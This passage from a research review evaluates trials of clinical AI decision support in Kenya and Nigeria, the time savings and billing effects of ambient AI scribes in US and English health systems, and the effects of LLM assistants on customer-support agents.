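| Higher-risk clinic | 329 patients at 3% | 9.87 | 24 patients at 4% | 0.96 |
| Lower-risk clinic | 90 patients at 0.75% | 0.68 | 585 patients at 1% | 5.85 |
| Both | 419 patients | 10.55 (2.5%) | 609 patients | 6.81 (1.1%) |

The assistant appears to more than double the failure rate only because most of its patients came from the riskier clinic. Randomisation didn't prevent this kind of imbalance in the trial because each clinic had only about six officers, so the chance allocation of one or two busy officers could cause it. When Agweyu and colleagues also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

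The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, calls the tool safe. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to it, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial gives limited information about rare harms. If the tool caused serious harm in 1 of every 1,600 visits, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such harm in 4,693 visits. At Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean 250 patients seriously harmed annually.

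The physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert. They rated the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's decision about the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

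Ignored alerts can't account for most of this. Even if the panel disapproved of every officer who ignored an alert and every officer who followed one completely, that would cover only 427 of the 716 cases. In at least 289, the officer had followed part of the advice. So getting officers to read alerts wouldn't be enough. Penda would also need to learn which parts they leave out and why. Some may have had good reasons that the panel couldn't see. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

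The saving on antibiotics was larger than the 4 cents per patient that Penda paid to run the model, but the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and supporting the tool. The researchers also chose to analyse spending after they had seen the main results. Officers prescribed antibiotics to about the same share of patients with fever in both groups (76% with the tool and 79% without), so the saving may come from cheaper drugs instead of fewer prescriptions. Much of the saving presumably goes to patients and insurers, while Penda pays for the model.

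### Better notes but no clear change in health

The simplest explanation for this gap is that most errors in primary care don't make patients visibly worse within two weeks. Colds get better after the wrong medicine too. Suppose, generously, that treatment errors cause all treatment failures and that the tool cuts both by 13%, the reduction Korom and colleagues found. Failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The sample size formula from earlier sections, multiplied by the trial's assumed design effect of 1.5, gives:

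n = 7.84 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0175 × 0.9825] / 0.0025² × 1.5 = about 69,000 patients per group

That is nearly 140,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a much larger effect than the earlier study gave reason to expect. They considered extending it to measure rarer outcomes, but simulations suggested they would need over 100,000 patients.

Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, to listen to his heart, and she heard signs of a possible heart defect. If she had missed these signs and his cold had cleared up, a call after two weeks might well have recorded a success.

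Patients' expectations could also hide a benefit. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients want an antibiotic they don't need and look for another clinic if they don't get it, so an officer who learned to refuse could have more patients coming back unhappy. This probably mattered little in the trial, since officers with the tool refused antibiotics about as often as the others.

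The control group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so many of the control officers had probably just used the tool for ten weeks. More would have used the first version in 2024. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, switching off the alerts would not have undone that, and the trial would underestimate the benefit of introducing AI Consult to staff who had never used it.

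It is also possible that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The Kenyan studies can't rule this out, because every judgement about the quality of care came from someone reading a record.

### How much the 16 clinics reveal about context

Agweyu and colleagues found little variation in the tool's effect between clinics. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.22 on the logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.67. Its meaning is easier to see as a range of odds ratios. With an average of 0.76, about 95% of clinics would fall within 0.76 × exp(±1.96 × standard deviation):

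| Standard deviation | Range of odds ratios across clinics |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| 0.22 | 0.49 to 1.17 |
| 0.67 | 0.20 to 2.83 |

The trial recorded only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, which is too few to show how much the tool's effect varied between clinics. The results are compatible with anything from an almost identical effect everywhere to one that cuts the odds of failure by four fifths in some clinics and nearly triples them in others. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls a clinic's estimate towards the average when the clinic has little data of its own, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

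Even a precise estimate would apply to only a narrow range of settings. All 16 clinics belonged to one private urban network and had the same record system, regular audits, peer review and feedback. Earlier automatic reminders and other quality work had already raised adherence to guidelines at Penda from 40% to over 90%. The trial couldn't test whether AI Consult depends on any of these conditions, because all the clinics shared them.

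Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards, where there are more errors to correct. That is plausible, but such clinics may also keep less detailed notes, and the model can only check what staff write down. In three of the 12 safety reports during the earlier study, the tool couldn't have helped because the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left too soon. A trial in public clinics would need to measure the quality of the notes as well as the number of errors, since poor notes could offset the benefit of having more errors to correct.

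### The drop in patients at risk of diabetes

One result in the trial favoured the control group, where officers classed 54% of adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 50% among officers with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified some patients who already had diabetes, so officers recorded them as diabetic instead of at risk. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but they or others could test its predictions.

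The gap of 4.7 percentage points amounts to about 135 patients. If reclassification explains all of it, the AI Consult group should contain about 135 more patients with an existing diabetes diagnosis. The software's logs should show that the model's output mentioned diabetes before the officer recorded it, and older records, prescriptions or blood tests should confirm that these patients had it. The trial reported almost the same number of patients diagnosed with diabetes in each group, 32 with the tool and 33 without, though these counts may include only new diagnoses.

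There are at least two other possibilities:

- The alerts took up officers' attention, and they asked fewer routine questions about diabetes. The records would then contain fewer entries for risk factors such as weight and family history, and no extra patients with known diabetes.
- The difference was chance. The researchers compared nine outcomes for specific conditions and prescriptions. If the tool affected none of them and they were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one looked statistically significant. In that case, the gap should disappear in another trial.

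The difference matters to Penda because the tool prevents unnecessary screening if reclassification is the explanation, but if the alerts distract officers, it causes them to miss people who need screening.

### Doctors who saw the same patients in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether better notes meant better care. They worked at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, from January to May 2025, with 21 community health workers and 660 patients. Each visit had five steps:

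1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients of suitable age and sex with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.
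5. The physician later rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

Because each patient had both plans, differences between patients couldn't distort the comparison. In the early weeks, physicians always saw the original plan first because of a software error, so the researchers based the ratings on 450 later patients.

The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was only 0.9 percentage points lower after revision, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some details improved slightly. For example, the share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%. The revised plans also included slightly more tests that the physicians thought useless.

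The laboratory results were no better. After reading the advice, the health workers dropped about 30 malaria tests, nearly all apparently unnecessary, and added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one was positive. They had originally failed to order an anaemia test for 45 of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, and after the advice they still failed to order one for 44.

The advice contained about 3.8 suggested changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they filtered the advice little better than the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment did.

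Three academic physicians then read the notes for 59 of the patients, with two reviewing each case. They judged that revision cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

Most of this disagreement seems to be about high blood pressure. The academic reviewers gave the revised plans more credit for dealing with it than the treating physicians did. The academics may have been thinking of the strokes that untreated high blood pressure causes years later. The treating physicians may have known that a patient with a sore leg was unlikely to start taking blood pressure pills. The prompt had told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, but the model raises it first in the sample answer that the researchers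 published.

The treating physicians aren't a perfect standard either. They also failed to order an anaemia test for 45 of the 49 patients who had the condition, so a plan could become more like theirs without becoming better.

### Setting or method?

The results from Kenya look better than those from Nigeria, and several differences could explain this:

| | Kenya | Nigeria | Why it might matter |
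|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Clinical officers who normally treat patients alone | Health workers who would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician | Weaker notes give the model less to work with |
| Advice | Sorted by urgency and shown at each step | Several suggestions at once, after the plan was complete | Staff may find it harder to pick out what is important |
| Experience | Months of use, with coaching before the trial | 25 to 40 patients each | Staff had less time to learn which advice to trust |
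| Consequences | Patients received the treatment | Nobody carried out the health workers' plans | Staff had less reason to question the advice |
| Judges of quality | Physicians who read the records | Mainly physicians who had examined the patients | Notes can improve more than care does |

Abaluck and colleagues tested part of the first explanation by giving the model the physician's description of each patient's symptoms and findings instead of the health worker's. The model's suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Weak notes therefore seem to be only a small part of the problem.

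The last row is probably the most important. Reviewers in Nigeria who judged quality by reading notes, as the Kenyan studies did, also saw a clear improvement. The treating physicians didn't see one in the same notes for the same patients, so differences between the countries can't explain that disagreement. It is therefore risky to rely on record reviews, including the Kenyan panel's verdict that 71.6% of officers' decisions about red alerts were unjustified. But 59 patients is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen them because the treating physicians saw serious harm in the original plan or a large change after revision.

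Two fairly small studies could distinguish between the explanations. Academic physicians could read a random sample of the Nigerian notes to see whether they prefer the revised plans for ordinary patients too. At Penda, a second clinician could examine a few hundred patients straight after the officer, without seeing the officer's notes, and then judge the officer's plan. If these clinicians also found fewer errors with AI Consult, the difference between the countries would more likely come from the staff, the design of the tool or the coaching. If they found no improvement, Penda would have good reason to think the tool mainly improves its records.

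## Note-taking assistants in hospitals and clinics

Penda's patients would gain very little if AI Consult only improved the notes. Ambient scribes are designed only to produce notes, and hospitals buy them mainly to save doctors time and reduce burnout, so researchers have measured those outcomes far more often than patients' health. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials and a large observational study, all in the United States.

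### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial at UCLA with 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes.

| Compared with usual care (95% interval) | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
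| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, on a scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The intervals for Nabla and DAX overlap a lot, so these results don't establish that Nabla saves time and DAX doesn't. A rough calculation, assuming the three groups were equally large and equally variable, puts the difference between the products at 7.8 percentage points, with an interval from about 0 to 15.5. A hospital choosing between them shouldn't rely much on this result.

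Doctors offered either scribe used it in only about a third of visits, so the trial measured the effect of offering a scribe. If Nabla saved time only in visits where doctors used it, and those visits normally needed as much writing as the others, it cut writing time in those visits by about 32% (9.5% / 0.295). The hospital would then gain more by finding out why doctors didn't use it in the other 70% of visits than by buying a slightly faster product.

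The other trial, led from Wisconsin, had a stepped-wedge design, in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that they spent about 22 minutes less per day on notes (95% interval 10 to 33). Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale. Work outside normal hours also fell by half an hour a day, but much of that drop came from a few extreme days, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the highest 3% of daily figures.

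Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received an AI scribe. In their difference-in-differences analysis, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes (about 10%) on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Their total time in the records system fell by only 13 minutes, perhaps because they used some of the saved time for messages and test results. They also saw 0.49 (1.7%) more patients a week.

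The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Clinicians with a scribe | Change in documentation, minutes per eight scheduled hours | Extra visits per week (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | −26.9 | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | −12.5 | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
| Surgical specialties | −7.0 | 0.37 (−0.28 to 1.01) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 | 1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) |
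| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −27.3 | 1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) |
| Used it less, or use unknown | −9.8 | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.57) |

Primary care clinicians saved twice as much time as medical specialists but had no clear increase in visits. The two groups' intervals for visits overlap, so this could be due to chance. It would also fit with saved time leading to more visits only where someone adds appointments to the schedule.

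Women saved more documentation time than men (20 minutes versus 11). They also worked 6 minutes less outside normal hours, while men showed no reduction. Across all clinicians, after-hours work fell by 3 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. So neither this study nor the Wisconsin trial gives solid evidence that a typical doctor with a scribe finishes earlier.

At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and at all five they chose how often to use it. The frequent users may have been clinicians whose visits suited a scribe. Only 32% of those with access used it in at least half of their visits, so a hospital that required everyone to use it that often might not save 27 minutes.

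### What doctors notice

Surveys of doctors give more favourable results. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 80% said it reduced their documentation time. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study at the University of California San Francisco, suggests that such answers are a poor guide to the amount of time saved. It compared 252 doctors' survey answers with the time logged by their software. Of these doctors, 86.5% thought the scribe had cut their documentation time, but their estimates of the time saved were not clearly related to the actual savings.

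In the researchers' model, a doctor whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly decreases" it. For a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large saving, the chance was 43%.

Most of the measured saving went to doctors who had been slow at documentation, since doctors who already write good notes quickly have little time to save. A hospital with a limited number of licences could use its logs to find the doctors who spend the longest on notes and offer them licences first. If it gave licences to the most enthusiastic doctors instead, it could easily miss those who would save the most time.

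Doctors may still be right to like their scribes. At UCLA, doctors with DAX saved hardly any time, yet their task load fell at least as much as that of doctors with Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris, the five-site study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the small time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout.

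One explanation is that a doctor with a scribe no longer has to listen, type and remember at once. An emergency clinician in London told interviewers they slept better after night shifts, without the usual worry that they had missed something. But the doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they hoped for may rate their work more favorably for a while. Task load fell similarly in UCLA's trial of AI record summaries, although clinicians mostly ignored the summaries. Neither scribe trial ran long enough to show whether the improvement lasts through a year of ordinary use.

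### The rise in billing

Advisory Board (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and health systems privately find it "quite clear" that scribes increase coding intensity, meaning that clinics bill more visits as complex or record more diagnoses per visit. Their agreement is useful evidence that coding has changed, but it doesn't show how much or why. The US government's auditor, GAO, still calls the overall effect on spending uncertain.

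The most informative study so far is Holmgren and colleagues' comparison of doctors in San Francisco who did and didn't adopt a scribe. UCSF's summary says that adopters billed 5.8% more units of work a week and had 2.8% more visits. These two figures are enough to estimate the change in units per visit:

- 1.058 / 1.028 = 1.029, or about 2.9% more units per visit

Roughly half of the increase therefore came from extra visits and half from billing more for each visit. The increase was worth about $3,044 per doctor per year at the rates of Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. Insurers didn't reject a larger share of the adopters' claims, which UCSF takes as a sign that the notes met their standards. This suggests that paperwork wasn't missing more often, but an insurer that sees only a detailed, consistent note has little reason to reject an inflated claim.

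Rotenstein and colleagues found a smaller increase, $167 per clinician per month. San Francisco was one of their five sites, so the two studies partly describe the same doctors. The extra 0.49 visits a week, or about 2.1 a month, would explain the whole $167 if each brought in $79. The researchers did not determine how much of the increase came from extra visits and how much from higher billing codes. None of the five health systems required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients, so the extra visits may have filled gaps in their schedules.

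Some health systems report much larger gains. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, mentions one that gained $1,004 per provider per month, six times the five-site average. Such success stories shouldn't guide a forecast, because a health system that gained nothing is less likely to advertise it, but they do show what buyers hope for. Axios found a case study on the website of Abridge, a leading scribe company, that attributes higher revenue to more accurate documentation.

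Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established patients.

This is weak evidence that scribes caused the rise. Trilliant had no comparison group, and scribes spread mostly towards the end of the period. New national rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a billing level, putting less weight on the patient's history and examination and more on the difficulty of the decision or the time spent. Trilliant's earlier work shows that high codes were becoming more common anyway. In physicians' offices, one such code rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and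 2023.

Trilliant thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation because unrelated health systems or their suppliers would have had to conspire. But health systems that buy similar software and face the same payment rules could all drift towards higher codes without coordinating.

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota are more worried about incentives than fraud. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash points out that scribes commonly come with billing tools, and that some suppliers advertise their ability to maximise the number and severity of recorded diagnoses. She puts the price of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month. Neither the $167 in the five-site study nor the $254 a month in San Francisco would cover that. Private insurers may pay more than Medicare, but these figures would still give a finance director a reason to ask for more visits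 or higher codes.

Neprash also worries about patients who book a free check-up, mention a sore knee, and later get a bill because the scribe's note led to the check-up being billed as a visit about a problem. If this happened often, patients might start withholding information from their doctors. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### More care, fuller records or inflated codes

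The increase in billing per visit has three possible explanations, and they call for different responses:

- More care. Doctors who aren't typing may ask about more problems and treat them. Higher bills would then pay for something, though not necessarily something worth the money.
- Fuller recording. Doctors do the same work as before, but the note now includes all of it. Insurers had been underpaying, at least by their own rules.
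- Inflated coding. The note or the billing tool makes the visit look more complex than it was.

*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which notes got longer while documentation time fell modestly. This result fits all three, so longer notes don't distinguish between them.

A national Medicare study led by Nong and Neprash will use claims data to separate extra visits from higher billing per visit. It compares clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, and is due to be completed in December 2026 (McDill, 2026). But a claim shows the billing code but not what happened during the visit, so it will be hard to distinguish fuller recording from inflated coding even with a very large claims study. According to Digital Health Insights, making that distinction requires a chart-by-chart analysis.

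Charts alone may not be enough either, because the scribe writes the chart. A better standard would be the recording of the visit. Researchers could record every visit but randomly hide the scribe's draft in half of them, so that doctors in those visits write their own notes. Expert coders would then listen to the recordings, without knowing which group each came from, and decide which code each visit deserved. Here are some invented results for the share of visits with a high code:

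| | Recording supports a high code | Clinic bills a high code | Clinic bills a high code that the recording doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft hidden | 50% | 42% | 2% |
| Draft shown, if doctors give more care | 56% | 48% | 2% |
| Draft shown, if notes are just fuller | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Draft shown, if codes are inflated | 50% | 48% | 8% |

Billing rises from 42% to 48% in every case, so the middle column does not distinguish the cases. Fuller recording and inflated coding produce the same totals in the first two columns, so researchers also need to compare individual visits.

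Scribes change what doctors say aloud. If a doctor mentions a patient's stable asthma just so that the scribe records it, the recording supports a higher billing code even though the doctor did nothing about the asthma. So researchers should also check whether tests, prescriptions and follow-up changed. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, made a similar check on hospital coding software rather than scribes. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that the association attributed part of an extra $942 million in costs to these tools and found no matching change in care. About 70% of the money involved secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, which software can pick up from a single blood result. Hospitals replied that the analysis lacked context, and the insurers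 have a stake in the result.

Trilliant argues that recordings make it easy to audit any suspicious claim, but this works only if the recordings are kept. One clinician in the London evaluation discussed below liked being able to tell patients that their information would disappear within 24 hours. Such deletion protects patients' privacy but would also remove the best evidence about billing.

Digital Health Insights reports that on 1 October 2025 Cigna began automatically paying many mid-level and high-level claims at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code. If other insurers do the same, the extra revenue may disappear and leave clinics with the cost of the scribe. A doctor who bills honestly but still types short notes could end up worse off than before scribes were introduced. The San Francisco data end in April 2025, before Cigna's change, so repeating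 the study today might produce a different result.

### England, where a longer note rarely earns more

English general practices are paid mostly for the patients on their lists, and a GP usually can't charge more by describing a visit as complex. Hospitals and GPs in England want scribes mainly to save time.

The largest English evaluation is Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tested a scribe made by the British company Tortus. The hospital's team started with actors, moved on to a small pilot with real families, and finally studied nine sites, including an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service. The results changed along the way:

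| | Simulated visits with actors | Pilot in the hospital's clinics | Five closely observed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8 | 11 | 104 |
| Length of visit | 26% shorter | Unchanged | 8% shorter |
| Quality of notes | Rated good or very good in 100% of cases, up from 43% | No consistent improvement | Not scored |
| Share of visit spent on direct care | Not reported | 80%, up from 71% | 86.5%, up from 70% |

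The simulation was much too optimistic about both time and quality. The team stopped scoring notes after the pilot because the raters disagreed too much, so the largest stage of the evaluation can't show objectively whether the notes were good.

The rise in direct care is impressive, but it partly reflects how observers defined direct care. They counted only time when the clinician talked to or examined the patient without doing anything else. Typing while listening did not count, so a tool that removes typing was bound to raise the figure. Patients may well value having the clinician's full attention. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a small study in Asia, found that doctors made more eye contact with patients when using a scribe, while visits stayed the same length.

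A more serious limitation is that the timing stopped when the patient left, so it missed any work clinicians did afterwards. Clinicians have to check and correct the draft, and some of that work could fall after the visit. Some clearly saved time overall, including one who used to take three weeks to finish letters and now took a few days. Another said finishing notes took longer because the draft had to be reconciled with the usual template. Each clinician also used the scribe after the comparison period, with no randomisation, so anything else that changed in between could have affected the results.

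In the emergency department, clinicians logged 6 minutes less per documentation task, or 47 minutes per shift. According to the evaluation, scribes could create £658 million of extra capacity a year across England's emergency departments if doctors can use 80% of the saved time to see more patients. At 40%, the projected gain would be roughly half as large. The projection also assumes that savings from one London department, where 24 clinicians used the scribe, would apply to more than 11,000 doctors.

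Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, studied an English Midlands pilot of a scribe built into the records system. They interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, secretaries, managers and suppliers, and watched 16 hours of consultations. Interviewees reported no material time savings overall, and none wanted to roll the scribe out fully yet.

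The interviews help explain why. GPs were already good at typing very short notes during the visit, so there wasn't much time to save. The scribe's summaries were long, left out details such as doses, and took effort to correct. One GP needed five minutes to read about a patient's last visit instead of the usual 20 seconds. A longer note can therefore take longer to read at every later visit, and a study that ends when the doctor signs the note won't measure that extra time.

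Clinicians also changed how they talked. Some explained their reasoning aloud, which a few thought was good for patients, while others felt robotic or "like a parrot". Several GPs valued the extra detail as protection if a patient complained. So notes can grow longer even where doctors aren't paid more for longer notes, because doctors also want a record in case of a legal dispute.

English practices also have a financial interest in what a scribe records, because they earn money under the Quality and Outcomes Framework for meeting targets for good care. Staff in the Midlands worried that the scribe might leave out the terms and details needed to claim this money. A scribe that recorded them reliably could raise a practice's income without changing anyone's treatment. This would be a smaller version of the American problem, and researchers could look for it by comparing claims before and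 after practices adopt a scribe.

The Midlands pilot lasted about four months, and some clinicians had used the scribe for only a few weeks when the researchers spoke to them, so they may have given up just before it became useful. The pilot is also a poor comparison with London because the products, training and workplaces differed. Primary care clinicians saved the most time in the American five-site study, while GPs in the Midlands saved little. American notes may take longer to write partly because they are used to justify bills. If so, the payment rule that makes scribes expensive for insurers is also part of the reason they are useful to doctors.

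### The NHS logic model

Shand and Morris, who are evaluating scribes for the NHS, have developed a logic model with colleagues. It starts with the technology, training and changes to the way people work. The next step is how staff actually use the scribe, which should reduce the time they spend on documentation. The last step is outcomes such as better patient experience, less burnout, safer care, more capacity or fewer staff leaving. The model also includes unintended effects, such as extra work at first while clinicians double-check the drafts.

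Most studies measure only documentation time. The American trials also measure one outcome, burnout, and the five-site study measures capacity. In that study, a 10% saving in documentation time came with 1.7% more visits. Those percentages need not match, because documentation is only part of a doctor's day. But it is clear from the model that someone has to decide what the saved time is for. An unchanged number of visits is a good result if the hospital wants doctors to rest, but a failure if it justified buying the scribe by promising shorter waiting lists.

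The largest gap in the research is on patients. Shand and Morris found that few studies measure patients' experience or safety, and those that do often invent their own measures. The studies may also miss the patients most likely to have problems. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the GPs were keen on technology, most practices served few people from deprived areas, and most of the patients interviewed were well educated and had a Western background. British GPs who use scribes say that errors are most common when several people are talking, when the history is complicated, and when the visit isn't in English.

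About a third of those GPs saw errors often or always, and 14% described errors with significant or critical implications. These figures are doctors' impressions of errors they caught. To estimate how many errors reach the record, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings and deliberately include visits with interpreters and relatives. They would also need to follow patients long enough to see whether a wrong dose or a missing allergy affected their care.

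### Three configurations to test

The studies suggest these context-mechanism-outcome configurations:

| Context | Mechanism | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians spend a long time on notes | With a draft in front of them, they find it easier to correct than to write, and use the scribe for most visits | Documentation takes less time | Supported |
| Insurers pay more for visits that look complex in the notes | Seeing more detail in the note, clinicians or coders feel safe choosing a higher code | Bills rise for the same care | Plausible |
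| Managers fill the saved time with extra appointments | Clinicians feel they can't spare the time to check drafts, and sign them anyway | More errors stay in the record, and exhaustion returns | Untested |

Evidence from San Francisco and the Midlands supports the configuration about documentation time. In San Francisco, slow documenters gained most, and in the Midlands, GPs who wrote very short notes gained little. The weak point of this evidence is that clinicians chose how much to use the scribe. The UCLA researchers balanced their groups on the time doctors had been spending on notes, so they could check whether the slower half saved more time. Equal savings among slow and fast doctors would mean the configuration has the wrong context, although 238 doctors may be too few for a clear answer.

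San Francisco's adopters billed more per visit, which is reason enough to take the second configuration seriously. But nobody has shown that the care stayed the same, or asked clinicians and coders how they chose the codes. Comparing American clinics that insurers pay by the visit with those that get a fixed sum per patient would be a weak test of the role of payment, because insurers often adjust the fixed sum for how ill the patients are, which rewards extra diagnoses too. English general practice would be a better comparison, provided that researchers look at diagnoses with no payment attached.

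No study has tested what happens when managers demand more appointments, because the hospitals with the best data didn't demand them. Doctors in San Francisco were told that they weren't expected to be more productive if they used a scribe. One clinician in the London evaluation feared having "patient after patient after patient", and said that typing up a visit was part of thinking about it. A hospital that does add appointments could compare the share of draft errors that doctors correct before and after the change. If the share didn't fall, the fear would look exaggerated.

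## Assistants in offices, call centres and software teams

Call centre staff already work the way the London clinician feared, taking one customer after another while software times every reply. That makes an assistant's effects easy to count, and researchers can follow millions of chats without phoning anyone two weeks later. Evaluation methods from health services mostly carry over to such workplaces, but employers outside medicine often haven't agreed on what a good result would be, which is a harder problem.

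### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered software questions from American small businesses. A tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. The firm introduced it mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people ran the training, so agents on the same team got the tool at different times. The researchers used this variation in timing for a difference-in-differences analysis.

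The tool raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents, while the most skilled fifth saw no clear change in speed and small falls in resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Experience mattered separately from skill. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

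The supplier had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the tool, so beginners may have learned from it what experts write. The researchers used the software's occasional crashes to check whether agents had learned from using it. During crashes, agents still finished chats faster than they had before they got the tool, provided they had followed its suggestions closely in their first month. The Polish endoscopists, by contrast, did worse on days without their software. But crashes were rare, and the researchers could measure only how quickly agents finished chats during them, not whether they solved the problem.

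*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of a newer assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba. The 5,940 agents studied had less than a year's experience and handled complaints and refunds on the company's shopping site, Taobao. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, about half had the assistant, which was built on Alibaba's Qwen models and drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat.

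Agents with access identified the customer's problem 8% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, perhaps because the company's rules on refunds and exchanges hadn't changed. A manager would therefore see a modest success in the ratings alone but no benefit in the repeat contacts alone.

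The effects also varied widely between agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial, and fell by 0.28 among the fifth with the highest. Repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points in the top group.

Some agents were in the top group partly through luck, so their ratings would have slipped anyway. A fair estimate therefore requires comparing them with equally high-rated agents who didn't have the assistant, which randomisation makes possible. The sizes of the largest effects still warrant some caution, because if the five groups had counted equally and the fourth had seen no change, the average gain would be about 0.16 points instead of 0.04.

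### Why the best agents may have got worse

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted top agents' way of working. Taobao's agents typically handle two or three chats at once. Here is the idea as a context-mechanism-outcome configuration, with the evidence for each part:

| | Configuration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A skilled agent has several chats open and a settled routine for moving between them | Earlier ratings stand in for skill, and no group was limited to one chat at a time |
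| Mechanism | With a draft ready at the start of each chat, the agent feels able to deal with another customer, and leaves the first one waiting | Logs record when agents switched chats, but not why |
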